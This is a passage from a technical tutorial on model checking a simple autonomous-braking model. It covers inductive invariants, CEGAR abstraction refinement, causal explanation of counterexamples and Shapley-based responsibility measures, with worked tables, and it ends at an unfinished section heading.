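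If the pass came from a bounded check, the engineer has to show that longer runs are safe too. With the correct assumption, the vehicle can reach 14 states, all within four steps, so a bound of k = 4 is enough. Larger systems may need a bound too high for the solver. The alternative is to prove the requirement for runs of any length with an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step and implies the requirement.

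A requirement that always holds often isn't an inductive invariant. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, illustrates this with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly replacing a with b and b with a + b. The value of a is never negative, but "a ≥ 0" is not inductive, because a step from a = 0 and b = −1 makes a negative. The program never reaches that state, but "a ≥ 0" doesn't exclude it. Adding "b ≥ 0" makes the condition inductive. In the braking example, "d > 0" allows (1, 2), from which even a sighting leads to a collision. The condition "d ≥ 1 and d ≥ v" excludes that state and is inductive under the close-range assumption. Anyone can confirm this by checking single steps, without repeating the search.

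An engineer could also test a pass by breaking the model on purpose. Suppose the close-range assumption stays in place but the brakes are disabled, so the speed stays the same after a sighting. The vehicle then hits the obstacle in three steps, and the check of G (d > 0) fails, as it should. The check also fails if the engineer instead lets the detector miss at distance 3. So the original pass depended on both the brakes and the assumption.

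Some passes survive this check when they shouldn't. For example, G (seen → F (v = 0)) passes on the version of the model in which an impact sets the speed to 0. Replacing F (v = 0) with "false" makes it fail, so sightings do occur. But the original formula still passes with the brakes disabled, because the obstacle stops the vehicle. A vacuity check that varied the trigger would give a warning, since the vehicle stops whether or not the detector sees anything. It would give the same warning for a vehicle that braked safely in every run, though, so the engineer might ignore it. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which connects a language model to a model checker, accepts a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model.

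### When the check fails

A counterexample may come from a fault in the system, a wrong formula, or a model that allows behavior the real system cannot produce. To tell which, the engineer can replay the run on the real system or in a simulator.

For software, the replay can be part of the check. Mc SimGrid, the tool that Laurent and colleagues use, runs the program's actual code inside a simulator that controls the order of events, so the code itself produces any violation the tool reports. The tool doesn't observe individual reads and writes to shared memory, so it can miss faults that depend on them.

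Replaying a run that involves a neural network is harder, because the model contains only the readings, not the images behind them. To reproduce the three misses, an engineer needs images taken at distances 6, 4 and 2 in which the real detector misses the obstacle. One such set would confirm that the detector can produce these readings. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that it can't, since the detector might still miss the obstacle in fog or at dusk.

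A program can decide whether a violating run is spurious when the run comes from a simplified version of a more detailed model. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If a modeller merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The simplified light can then stay on "go" forever and violate the requirement that it always turns red again, even though the real light satisfies that requirement.

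Their method, usually called CEGAR, uses each spurious run to improve the simplified model, or abstraction. The braking example shows how it works if the detector never misses at distance 3 or less and the abstraction records the distance but not the speed:

1. Build the abstraction. It has seven states, one for each distance from 0 to 6. There is a step from one distance to another if the vehicle could make it at any speed.
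2. Check the abstraction. If it passes, the detailed model passes too. Here it fails, and the shortest violation goes through distances 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.
3. Follow this run in the detailed model, keeping track of the states that the vehicle could really be in. These are (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1). From (1, 1) a sighting stops the vehicle at (1, 0), so it can't reach distance 0 and the run is spurious. If the vehicle could have followed it to the end, the tool would have reported a real counterexample.
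4. Find out what the abstraction confused. At distance 1 it merged (1, 1), which the vehicle reaches but which doesn't lead to a collision, with (1, 2), which leads to a collision but which the vehicle never reaches.
5. Split that abstract state so that (1, 1) and (1, 2) are separate, and check again.

The state (1, 0) could be grouped with either (1, 1) or (1, 2). If it is grouped with (1, 1), the next check passes, and the proof needs only eight abstract states. If it is grouped with (1, 2), the abstraction still allows a collision, because the vehicle can move from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the method needs another round. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new states is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They use a quicker rule that always removes the spurious run but may create more states than necessary. In this example, it would group (1,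 0) with (1, 2).

CEGAR found a previously unknown bug in a multimedia processor from Fujitsu after three rounds of refinement. Engineers had already simplified the design by hand, but it still had about 500 registers, and two leading model checkers failed to verify it.

Later tools often choose the missing detail by Craig interpolation, the subject of Rümmer's survey. The tool cuts a spurious run in two and looks for a formula that follows from the first part, rules out the second, and uses only variables the two parts share. If the cut is at distance 1, "d ≥ 1 and v ≤ 1" is such a formula. It separates (1, 1) from (1, 2) and shows why the collision can't happen.

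The method always finishes if the detailed model has finitely many states, because each split leaves fewer states to separate. It may not finish on programs with unlimited data. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025), which applies CEGAR to C programs, therefore lists three outcomes: a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout that leaves the question open.

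No detailed model of the detector exists to compare a run with, so an engineer who suspects that a run is spurious has to add an assumption and find evidence for it. Suppose tests suggest that the detector never misses twice in succession. The model must now record the previous reading as well as the distance and speed. The run with three misses disappears, and a bounded check with k = 3 passes. With k = 4 it fails. The alternating run that defeated this assumption earlier is still possible, and so is a second one that begins with a sighting:

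| Readings | States after (6, 2) |
|---|---|
| missed, seen, missed, seen | (4, 2), (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) |
| seen, missed, seen, missed | (5, 1), (3, 2), (2, 1), (0, 2) |

Breadth-first search returns only one of these runs. It returns the second run if it tries "seen" before "missed", and the first run otherwise. The 11-step run from the depth-first search also remains possible, since it never has two misses in a row. Better evidence for this assumption would not remove any of these collisions, so the engineer needs a stronger assumption or a different controller.

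## Finding which events in the run led to the violation

Once an engineer has found images that reproduce the run with three misses and has accepted it as a real counterexample, the next job is to work out which of its events led to the violation. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) review 116 publications and describe a counterexample as only the symptom of a fault.

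Methods for finding the events that matter can give different results for the same run because they are designed to answer different questions. To compare them on the braking example, this section uses each one to explain why the vehicle eventually hits the obstacle. It also assumes that the detector reports "seen" at every step after the ones listed. These later readings don't affect the original run, since nothing changes after the collision, but they determine what happens when an engineer changes an earlier reading.

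### When the collision became inevitable

Laurent and colleagues define the critical transition of a violating run as the step after which every continuation violates the requirement. From the state before that step, some continuation would have satisfied the requirement.

In a small model, an engineer can find this step by working backwards. They start with the set of collision states, add any state whose next states are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing to add. In the braking example, the set starts with (0, 1) and (0, 2). The state (1, 2) is added because both of its steps end in a collision, and no other state qualifies. The critical transition is the step where a run enters this set. In the run with three misses, it is the last miss, from (2, 2) to (0, 2). A sighting at (2, 2) would have led to (1, 1) and then to a stop at (1, 0).

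Six transitions in the model enter the set from outside, and all six are detector misses at distance 3 or less. The requirement held under the assumption that the detector never misses at that range because this assumption removes every critical transition.

Laurent and colleagues need a different procedure because their tool runs real programs and doesn't store the states. The tool works backward from the end of the failing run, trying alternatives it has not yet explored, until it finds an execution that succeeds. This is quick if the critical transition is near the end. It is slowest when the first action is the critical one, because the tool then has to explore everything that could follow that action. This happens in the deadlock described earlier, where the program is bound to get stuck if the second process sends its message first.

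The critical transition shows when the violation became inevitable, but not everything that led to it. It leaves out the first two misses, which brought the vehicle to a point where a third would make the violation inevitable. Laurent and colleagues give a similar example with two separate pairs of processes, where the processes within each pair block each other and the critical transition identifies only one pair.

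### The nearest run that passes

Another approach compares the violating run with the most similar passing run. Groce, Chaki and colleagues do this in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. For Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if the effect is absent from the most similar possible worlds in which the cause is absent. They replace possible worlds with runs of a program, so a violation depends on an event if some run with neither is closer to the original run than any run with the violation but not the event.

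Their tool, explain, works on C programs:

1. A bounded model checker finds a counterexample, using a formula with a separate variable for each assignment in the program.
2. The tool writes a second formula whose solutions are passing runs. For each variable, it adds a marker that is 1 if the value differs from the counterexample and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A solver finds the passing run with the smallest total of markers.
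4. The tool lists the differences between the two runs.
5. It removes any differences that were not needed to avoid the violation.

One of their examples is a program that should find the smallest and largest of three inputs. One line mistakenly stores a new smallest value in the variable for the largest. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program reports that the smallest is 1 and the largest is 0. The nearest passing run, in which all the inputs are 1, has five differences from the failing run. One is that the condition guarding the faulty line is false, which leads the programmer to that line. Another is on a line that neither run executes, so the last step removes it.

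In the braking example, the simplest measure of distance is the number of changed readings. The table shows the effect of changing one miss to a sighting.

| Changed reading | States after (6, 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| first | (5, 1), (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1) | collision |
| second | (4, 2), (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) | collision |
| third | (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | stops |

The nearest passing run therefore changes only the third miss. However, a bounded check that stopped after three steps would count all three runs as passing, because the first two have not yet reached the obstacle. The solver might then return a run in which the vehicle crashes one step later. Including changes in d and v in the distance avoids this problem in this case, because the three runs then differ from the original in 5, 4 and 3 values, and the third is again the nearest.

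Even with a suitable bound, several passing runs can be equally close to the counterexample, and the explain tool picks one arbitrarily. Groce and colleagues warn that the chosen run may show a way to avoid the consequences of a fault rather than the fault itself. The user can then add an assumption that rules out this run and try again. Only one of their examples needed an assumption that a tool could not have added automatically.

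*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) applies a similar test to states instead of events. It removes the suspected states from the transition system and checks whether the nearest remaining run avoids the violation. For some distance measures, this check takes only two shortest-path searches, so it is feasible for large models.

### Causes that have a backup

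Correcting both of the first two misses would have made the vehicle stop at (4, 0), despite the third miss. Changing one reading at a time does not show that these two misses mattered, because the collision still happens when only one of them is corrected.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that covers such cases. As *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* sets it out, an event is an actual cause of a violation if it meets three conditions:

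- The event and the violation both happened.
- There is a contingency, meaning a change to other variables, under which changing the event avoids the violation. If the event stays as it was, the violation must still happen, even when only part of the contingency applies or when other variables return to their original values.
- The event is minimal, so no part of it would meet the second condition alone.

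The engineer can test the first miss by using a sighting at step 2 as the contingency. The readings missed, seen, missed lead to a collision, but seen, seen, missed do not, so the first miss is a cause. The second miss is also a cause, with a sighting at step 1 as the contingency, and the third needs no contingency. All three misses are therefore actual causes, although the third seems more important. Measures of responsibility, such as Shapley values, can quantify that difference.

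Halpern later changed the definition so that the test may hold other variables only at their original values. If the readings are the only variables, the third miss is still a cause by itself under this version, but the first two are a cause only as a pair. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) adds a similar contingency to models with clocks. It copies the model for each step of the run and adds transitions that return a component to where it originally was at that step.

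Beer, Ben-David and Chockler (2012) applied Halpern and Pearl's definition to counterexamples in *Explaining counterexamples using causality*, the basis of the tool mentioned earlier that marks causes with red dots. The variables are the signal values at each step, and the formula alone determines whether a set of values is a violation. For G (d > 0) and the run with three misses, the only red dot would be where d > 0 becomes false, which an engineer can see without help.

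The dots are more useful for complicated formulas. The run "seen, missed, seen, seen" violates the requirement that the vehicle stop within two steps of every sighting, G (seen → F≤2 (v = 0)). The tool would mark "seen" at step 1 and the nonzero values of v at steps 1, 2 and 3. Changing any one of these four values would make the trace satisfy the formula. The sighting at step 3 gets no dot because the vehicle stops one step later. The engineer learns which sighting was not followed by a stop in time, but not why, because the tool has no rules connecting readings to speed.

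*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* describes a tool that finds the events in a trace that caused a violation. It suits verification engineers, who need to know which condition failed before they hand the problem to the designer. Finding the exact set of causes takes too long for an interactive tool, so this one approximates the set in a single pass through the trace. The approximation differs from the exact set only in contrived examples.

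Including the system's rules adds many more possible causes. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) narrows them down with a solver that finds which inputs forced the system to take each step of the run. It keeps these inputs and any others that could affect the formula directly, and proves that the resulting set contains every actual cause. In the braking example, this would rule out the readings after the collision, since they don't affect the vehicle.

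### Causes that are temporal properties

A list of events does not show how they combine. Someone told that all three misses are causes might think the collision needed all of them. Lists are also awkward for a lasso, where an event in the loop happens infinitely often and the cause of the violation may be one occurrence or all of them.

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, therefore describe a cause as a property of the whole sequence of inputs. In the braking example, the inputs are the readings. One sequence is at least as close to the original as another if every reading it changes is also changed in the other. A property is the cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

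- The original inputs have the property, and every run with those inputs shows the effect.
- For every input sequence without the property, there is a sequence at least as close to the original that also lacks the property and lets the system avoid the effect.
- No stricter property meets the first two conditions.

Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that a run has at most one such cause and gave a simpler description of it. An input sequence belongs to the cause if every run of the system that is at least as close to the original as that sequence is shows the effect. For the run with three misses, this excludes any sequence that changes the third miss, because changing that miss alone prevents the collision. It also excludes any sequence that changes both of the first two. All other sequences belong to the cause. The cause is therefore "the detector misses at step 3 and at one or both of steps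 1 and 2", or M₃ ∧ (M₁ ∨ M₂), where Mᵢ means that the detector misses at step i.

The second condition looks roundabout because infinite runs may have no closest alternative. Suppose a client requests a resource at every step and receives it infinitely often. To prevent this, the client would have to stop making requests at some point. Stopping after 100 steps is closer to the original run than stopping after 99, stopping after 101 is closer still, and so on forever. An earlier definition by Coenen and colleagues considered only the closest alternatives, so its test passed automatically when none existed. Restricting which runs count as close could avoid this, but it made the calculation much slower.

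The tool by Finkbeiner and colleagues, CORP, computes the cause with automata:

1. It builds an automaton that reads three runs side by side (the original, a closer alternative and a more distant one) and accepts them if they really are in that order.
2. It requires the closer alternative to be a run of the system without the effect.
3. It removes the closer alternative from what the automaton reads. The automaton now accepts the more distant sequences for which such an alternative exists, which are exactly the sequences outside the cause.
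4. It builds the complement, an automaton that accepts the opposite sequences, and fixes the original run to be the counterexample. The result accepts exactly the sequences in the cause.

Building complements takes a lot of computation, and the final automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the effect's description. The researchers tested CORP on arbiters, which share a resource among several clients. In the largest case, with four clients, CORP took 33 seconds to find why one client received the resource infinitely often. With the earlier restrictions on closeness, it did not finish within a minute. The cause was simply that the client requested the resource infinitely often, but the automaton describing it had 214 states, and the researchers had to work out the short formula by hand.

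They also explained faults in circuits that a neural network had designed. In one case, four input values in the first three steps together caused the violation, and changing any one of them removed it. The automata for these circuits had between 2 and 60 states, so some would still be hard for an engineer to read.

Caltais and colleagues describe causes as ordered patterns of events, such as the repeating calls that kept their lift away from floor 2. These patterns are easier to read, but Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that they can express the order of events but not their exact timing. Timing matters in the braking example because "a miss followed by another miss" describes both the run with three misses and the run missed, missed, seen, seen, which ends safely.

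### What was enough, and what would have to change

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) adapts two ideas from research on explaining neural networks. A sufficient reason for an effect, such as a violation, is a set of input events from the run such that every run of the system with those events also shows the effect. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A contrastive explanation is a run of the system in which some inputs are changed and the effect doesn't occur. It is minimal if changing only some of those inputs can't prevent the effect.

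Their main example is a biased arbiter with two users. It grants every request from user 1, but after user 1's first request, it never grants user 2 access. In the counterexample, both users request access at every step, and user 2 never gets it. The minimal sufficient reason is just user 1's request at the first step. No later request would be enough, because user 2 could already have had access by then.

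To find the sufficient reasons for the collision, an engineer can keep some of the misses and check whether the vehicle still crashes when the detector sees the obstacle at all the remaining steps. This is the best case because replacing a miss with a sighting never causes a collision in this model.

| Fixed misses | States after (6, 2) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (5, 1), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, 0) | no |
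| 1 and 2 | (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | no |
| 1 and 3 | (4, 2), (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (5, 1), (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1) | yes |

Holding only miss 1 or only miss 2 fixed is not enough either, so there are two minimal sufficient reasons: misses 1 and 3, and misses 2 and 3. If the effect were "the vehicle crashes within three steps", the only minimal sufficient reason would be all three misses together.

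There are also two minimal contrastive explanations. One changes miss 3, and the other changes both miss 1 and miss 2. The second is also minimal, even though it changes more readings, because changing only one of those two misses wouldn't prevent the collision. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe proved that a minimal contrastive explanation always changes at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason, as both of these do. An engineer could use a sufficient reason to decide which misses to stage when reproducing the collision on a test track, and a contrastive explanation to see which changes would have prevented it.

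Some effects have no minimal sufficient reason. For example, if the effect is that user 1 gets access infinitely often, any infinite set of that user's requests is sufficient, and removing one request always leaves another sufficient set. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also define temporal sufficient reasons, which are properties of the inputs. In this example, the minimal temporal sufficient reason is that user 1 makes requests infinitely often.

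A minimal temporal sufficient reason always exists, but it is the same for every run that shows the effect, because it covers all the input sequences that produce it. For the braking example, it would include every sequence of readings that ends in a collision, such as the readings in the 11-step run in which the vehicle creeps forward. Unlike M₃ ∧ (M₁ ∨ M₂), which describes what went wrong in one run, it describes the weaknesses of the whole system.

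The table shows how hard these problems are in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and LTL model checking is among the hardest problems in it.

| Task | What Frenkel and Rutman Moshe proved |
|---|---|
| Check that a set of events is a sufficient reason | PSPACE-complete |
| Check that it is also minimal | PSPACE-hard, with a double-exponential upper bound |
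| Find a minimal sufficient reason | at most triple-exponential in the formula |
| Find the minimal temporal sufficient reason | exponential in the formula |
| Check that a run is a minimal contrastive explanation | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a minimal contrastive explanation | at most double-exponential in the formula |

According to the paper's introduction, all the checking problems are PSPACE-complete, but the proofs leave a large gap between the lower and upper bounds for minimal sets of events.

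The prototype took about 0.4 seconds to check each of seven proposed temporal reasons, while CATS, an earlier tool, took between 0.5 and 20 seconds. The prototype tests for sufficient reasons and CATS tests for actual causes, and they disagreed on two of the seven. In one of these, the arbiter grants access in turn whether or not anyone makes a request. The prototype accepted "user 1 eventually makes a request" as sufficient, which is true but uninformative because the grants happen anyway. CATS rejected it as a cause. A sufficient reason that isn't minimal can therefore mislead an engineer about which events mattered.

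### When the model doesn't fix what would have happened

Most of these results depend on treating the detector's readings as inputs. In a plain transition system, (2, 2) has two possible next states, and the model doesn't record why the vehicle went to one rather than the other. Without recorded readings, the question "what would have happened if the detector had seen the obstacle at step 3?" has no single answer. The vehicle would reach (1, 1), then stop if the detector saw the obstacle again or collide if the detector missed it again.

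In *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) develop Lewis's distinction between "would" and "might". When there are several closest alternatives, a "would" statement must be true in all of them, and a "might" statement in at least one. If the later readings are left open, it is true that the vehicle might have stopped but false that it would have stopped.

The usual solution is to name each choice and make it an input. The later sightings are then part of the recorded run and stay the same when the engineer changes an earlier reading. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe require every state and input to lead to exactly one next state. Finkbeiner and colleagues allow other choices to remain open, but proved that a run has no cause if the same inputs could also have led to a run without the effect.

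For example, suppose the brakes sometimes fail, so that the speed stays the same after a sighting, and the model leaves open whether they fail at each step. If they fail three times in a row, the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the detector worked at every step. The same readings with working brakes would have been safe, so no property of the readings caused the collision. If the engineer makes brake failure an input, the method identifies the brakes failing at all three steps as a cause. If they had worked at any one of those steps and from step 4 onwards, the vehicle would have stopped in time.

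Treating the readings as inputs also assumes that changing one leaves the others unchanged. That may be wrong for a real detector. If the detector had detected the obstacle at step 1, the vehicle would have taken the next image from distance 5 instead of 4, and the detector might not have missed the obstacle there. The claim that the second miss was a backup for the first therefore depends on this assumption. An engineer could test the claim by replaying the changed run in a simulator and letting the detector process the new images.

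### Which parts of the system may vary

The other collision discussed earlier, with readings "missed, seen, missed, seen", looks similar to the run with three misses if only the readings can change. The table compares the two runs.

| Method | Missed, missed, missed | Missed, seen, missed, seen |
|---|---|---|
| Critical transition | (2, 2) to (0, 2) | (3, 1) to (1, 2) |
| Nearest passing run, by changed readings | changes miss 3 | changes the miss at step 1 or at step 3 |
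| Actual causes, allowing contingencies | each of the three misses | each of the two misses |
| Temporal cause | M₃ ∧ (M₁ ∨ M₂) | M₁ ∧ M₃ |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | misses 1 and 3; misses 2 and 3 | misses 1 and 3 |
| Minimal contrastive explanations | change miss 3; change misses 1 and 2 | change miss 1; change miss 3 |

Every row except the first contains only readings, because nothing else was allowed to vary. But the critical transition of the second run also involves a decision by the controller, which sped up again after a single miss. The engineer could also let the controller's response to a miss vary between speeding up and keeping the same speed. The earlier comparison of the two controllers showed that keeping the same speed would have prevented the second collision but not the first. The decision to speed up is therefore a cause of the second collision only.

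The first run suggests a problem with perception, and the second suggests a problem with control. Breadth-first search returns the first run because it is shorter. An engineer who explained only that run might retrain the detector and never examine the controller's rule.

One objection is that the causes depend on which variables the engineer allows to vary. Adding the controller's response to these variables made the controller a cause of the second collision. If the controller could also brake after a miss, it would become a cause of the first, because braking at step 3 would take the vehicle from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The detector and controller teams could each choose variables that put the blame on the other.

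*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* acknowledges that causes depend partly on the model. In its example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a simple model, both throws are causes because either would have broken the bottle without the other. If variables for which rock arrives first are added, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

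Choosing the variables is part of stating the question. "Which readings caused the collision?" and "Which of the controller's decisions caused it?" are different questions, and each has an answer that anyone can check once the model and definition are fixed. An explanation should therefore list what was allowed to vary. An engineer can also repeat the analysis with more variables to see whether an event is still a cause. In the braking example, the miss at step 3 is still a cause of both collisions when the controller's response to a miss can vary.

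Engineers can also settle the choice before seeing a counterexample by deciding what each component must do. If the detector must never miss an obstacle at distance 3 or less, it broke that rule at step 3 in both runs, and the controller is not at fault. If the design must tolerate an occasional miss at close range, the controller's rule is at fault in the second run. The objection is much stronger when nobody has assigned these duties in advance, because a team can then choose the variables after seeing which answer each choice produces.

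## Dividing responsibility for the violation among states and components

Responsibility measures assign each state or component a number between 0 and 1 for its share of the violation. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2021) note in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that the number may mean little by itself but can be used to rank events by causal relevance. A ranking can help an engineer decide where to look first, which an unranked list of causes may not do.

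*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) defined a forward measure of responsibility, based on everything the model could do. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to counterexamples for safety properties, giving a backward measure based on one violating run. Baier and colleagues later extended the backward measure to other requirements and much larger models.

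### Freeing some of the choices

The backward measure treats each state as the owner of the choice between its next steps. To find out whether a set of states, C, could have prevented the violation, the tool does the following:

1. At every state of the run that is not in C, it deletes all steps except the one the run took. Baier and colleagues call this engraving. States in C, and all states that are not on the run, keep their steps.
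2. It sets up a game between a defender, who tries to avoid the violation, and an opponent, who tries to cause it. The defender picks the next step at the states in C.
3. It gives C the value 1 if the defender can avoid the violation whatever the opponent does, and 0 otherwise.

The run contains no evidence about what would happen at states it never visited, so the engineer has to choose who controls them. The defender controls them all in the optimistic reading, while the opponent controls those outside the set C in the pessimistic one.

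Suppose an engineer frees only (2, 2) in the run with three misses. Engraving keeps the misses at (6, 2) and (4, 2). At (2, 2) the defender picks a sighting, which takes the vehicle to (1, 1), a state the run never visited. In the optimistic reading, the defender picks another sighting there and the vehicle stops at (1, 0). In the pessimistic reading, the opponent picks a miss there and the vehicle hits the obstacle.

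### From sets to individual shares

To turn the values of sets into a share for each state, Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it together. The responsibility of a state s is

Resp(s) = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ γ(C ∪ {s}) − γ(C) ]

Here n is the number of states, and the sum runs over every set C of states that does not contain s. |C| is the size of C, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! = 1. γ(C) is the value of C, and C ∪ {s} is C with s added. The last bracket is 1 if adding s makes the violation avoidable, and 0 if it makes no difference.

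The fraction in front weights the terms as if the engineer freed the states one at a time in a random order. Resp(s) is then the probability that the violation first becomes avoidable when s is freed. The shares add up to 1 as long as the model has some run without the violation.

In the optimistic reading of the run with three misses, freeing any one of (6, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 2) is enough to avoid the collision. A sighting at (6, 2) leads to (5, 1), where a second sighting stops the vehicle at (5, 0). From (4, 2), two sightings stop it at (3, 0). No other state affects the outcome, so the calculation needs only these three. For (6, 2), the last bracket is 1 only when C is empty, because any other set already contains a state that is enough on its own. Its share is therefore 0! · 2! / 3! = 1/3, and the other two states also get 1/3.

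This differs from the but-for test, in which only the third miss mattered. That test changed one reading and kept the later ones, so the detector still missed twice more after the vehicle braked at (6, 2). In the optimistic game, the detector works correctly once the vehicle has left the original run. The game therefore shows where the vehicle could still have avoided the violation, but not which single correction would have prevented it.

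The last state on the run with an optimistic share is the last point where the violation could have been avoided. Baier and colleagues used this to analyse a lost twelve-move game of peg solitaire. The last position with a share came just before the eighth move, so that move made the game unwinnable.

The Shapley value also reflects how many ways a state can make a difference. In an example by Mascle and colleagues, a system that tests two servers works only if one particular state and at least two of three others behave well. The Shapley value is 1/2 for the essential state and 1/6 for each of the others. A simpler measure, based only on the smallest set in which each state matters, gives all four states 1/3.

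### Friendly components and hostile environments

The pessimistic reading can also give shares to states that the run never visited. The table shows this for the run with three misses. It groups the states by distance to keep the numbers readable, so an engineer frees all the choices at one distance together. The last column gives the forward measure, which has no run to engrave and lets the opponent control every state outside C.

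| Distance | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In the pessimistic column, no single distance is enough, because the vehicle needs two sightings to stop and the opponent will not supply the second. The smallest sufficient sets are the pairs 6 and 5, 4 and 3, and 2 and 1, so each of the six distances gets a share of 1/6. Any set that contains none of these pairs fails, even if it is larger. For example, if the engineer frees 6, 3 and 2 and the defender picks a sighting at (6, 2), the opponent also picks a sighting at (5, 1), which stops the vehicle at (5, 0). Two misses then take it through (4, 1) to (2, 2). The defender's next sighting leads to (1, 1), where the opponent picks a miss and the vehicle crashes. If the defender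 picks a miss at (6, 2) instead, the engraved miss at (4, 2) also leads to (2, 2).

In the forward column, distances 2 and 1 together are no longer enough. The opponent can take the vehicle through (5, 1) and (3, 2) to (1, 2), where a collision is inevitable. Adding distance 3 blocks this route, which is why the requirement held when we assumed that the detector never misses at distance 3 or less.

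The optimistic reading suits a system whose other parts normally cooperate, such as one with a detector that usually works. Under the pessimistic reading, a set of states gets credit only for what it could guarantee, so this reading suits a hostile or unpredictable environment, such as one with fog or an attacker.

The choice can change which component looks important. Suppose the controller can either speed up or keep its speed after the detector misses, and the engineer compares the detector's choices as one group with the controller's as another.

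| Run | Reading | Detector | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed, missed, missed | either | 1 | 0 |
| missed, seen, missed, seen | optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| missed, seen, missed, seen | pessimistic | 1 | 0 |

In the first run, the vehicle is already at its maximum speed, so the controller's two options have the same effect. In the second, a controller that is free to choose can keep the speed unchanged at (3, 1), which takes the vehicle to (2, 1). The vehicle then stops if the detector sees the obstacle, as the optimistic reading assumes. If the detector keeps missing it, as the pessimistic reading assumes, the vehicle crashes even though the controller never speeds up again. An engineer who used only the pessimistic reading would therefore overlook a rule that is worth changing.

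*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) allows a mixture of the two. The engineer can mark some states as auxiliary, which the defender always controls, and others as adversarial, which the defender never controls. Neither kind receives a share of the responsibility. The same analysis could then include a cooperative braking system and hostile weather.

### The cost of computing the shares

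For safety properties, the optimistic reading takes much less computation. Baier and colleagues proved that a state has an optimistic share only if freeing that state alone makes it possible to avoid the violation. A program can therefore test the states one at a time and give each of the k states that pass a share of 1/k. The calculation takes time at most proportional to the square of the model's size.

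The pessimistic reading has no such shortcut. Deciding whether a state has any share of the responsibility is NP-complete, and computing the share is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The forward measure is equally hard to compute. A direct calculation has to consider every set of states, and each added state doubles the number of sets, so the calculation becomes impractical at about 30 states.

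Grouping states reduces the number of sets. The running time is exponential in the number of groups but linear in the number of states, and in the 2024 experiments the tool handled models of up to 500,000 states with seven groups. Engineers can group states by the value of a variable, as in the distance table, or by module (a separately written part of the program). Several modules may be able to move from the same state, so the tool adds a scheduler that first chooses which one moves, and the scheduler receives its own share of the responsibility.

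Random sampling can also estimate responsibility shares. For a file-transfer protocol with 5,192 states, a minute of sampling did not cover enough sets of states to give reliable shares for individual states. After Baier and colleagues grouped the states by which of the file's 64 pieces was being sent, one second of sampling gave shares with a standard deviation of 0.0006.

Groups chosen by hand may hide the states that matter. A group's share is not the sum of its members' shares, and in one small example a group has a share of 0 although its two members have 1/2 and 1/4 when scored separately. The refinement algorithm of Baier and colleagues finds suitable groups automatically:

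1. Put all the states into one block, or a few.
2. Find the blocks that make a difference, which means that adding the block to some set of other blocks turns a loss for the defender into a win.
3. If any of these blocks contains more than one state, split it and return to step 2.
4. Stop when every block that makes a difference is a single state. These are exactly the states with a share.

The program never has to split a block that makes no difference, however many states it contains. The best way to split any other block is to find the states from which the defender can win only with the block's help, and split off one that has a step out of this region. For safety properties, at least one such boundary state always has a share of the responsibility. When the program instead chose at random from the whole region, it exceeded the 60-second limit on all nine test models.

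The table gives running times with one starting block. "Candidates" are the states left after the program removes those that obviously have no influence.

| Model | States | Candidates with a share | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial model with one decisive state | 999,002 | 1 of 332,999 | over 60 s | 1.73 s |
| generals coordinating an attack | 60 | 20 of 38 | over 60 s | 0.96 s |
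| railway station | 84 | 24 of 27 | 25.93 s | 7.65 s |
| philosophers sharing forks | 36 | 22 of 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |

The gains are greatest when few states matter. In the last model every candidate has a share, so refinement only adds work.

### The medical laboratory

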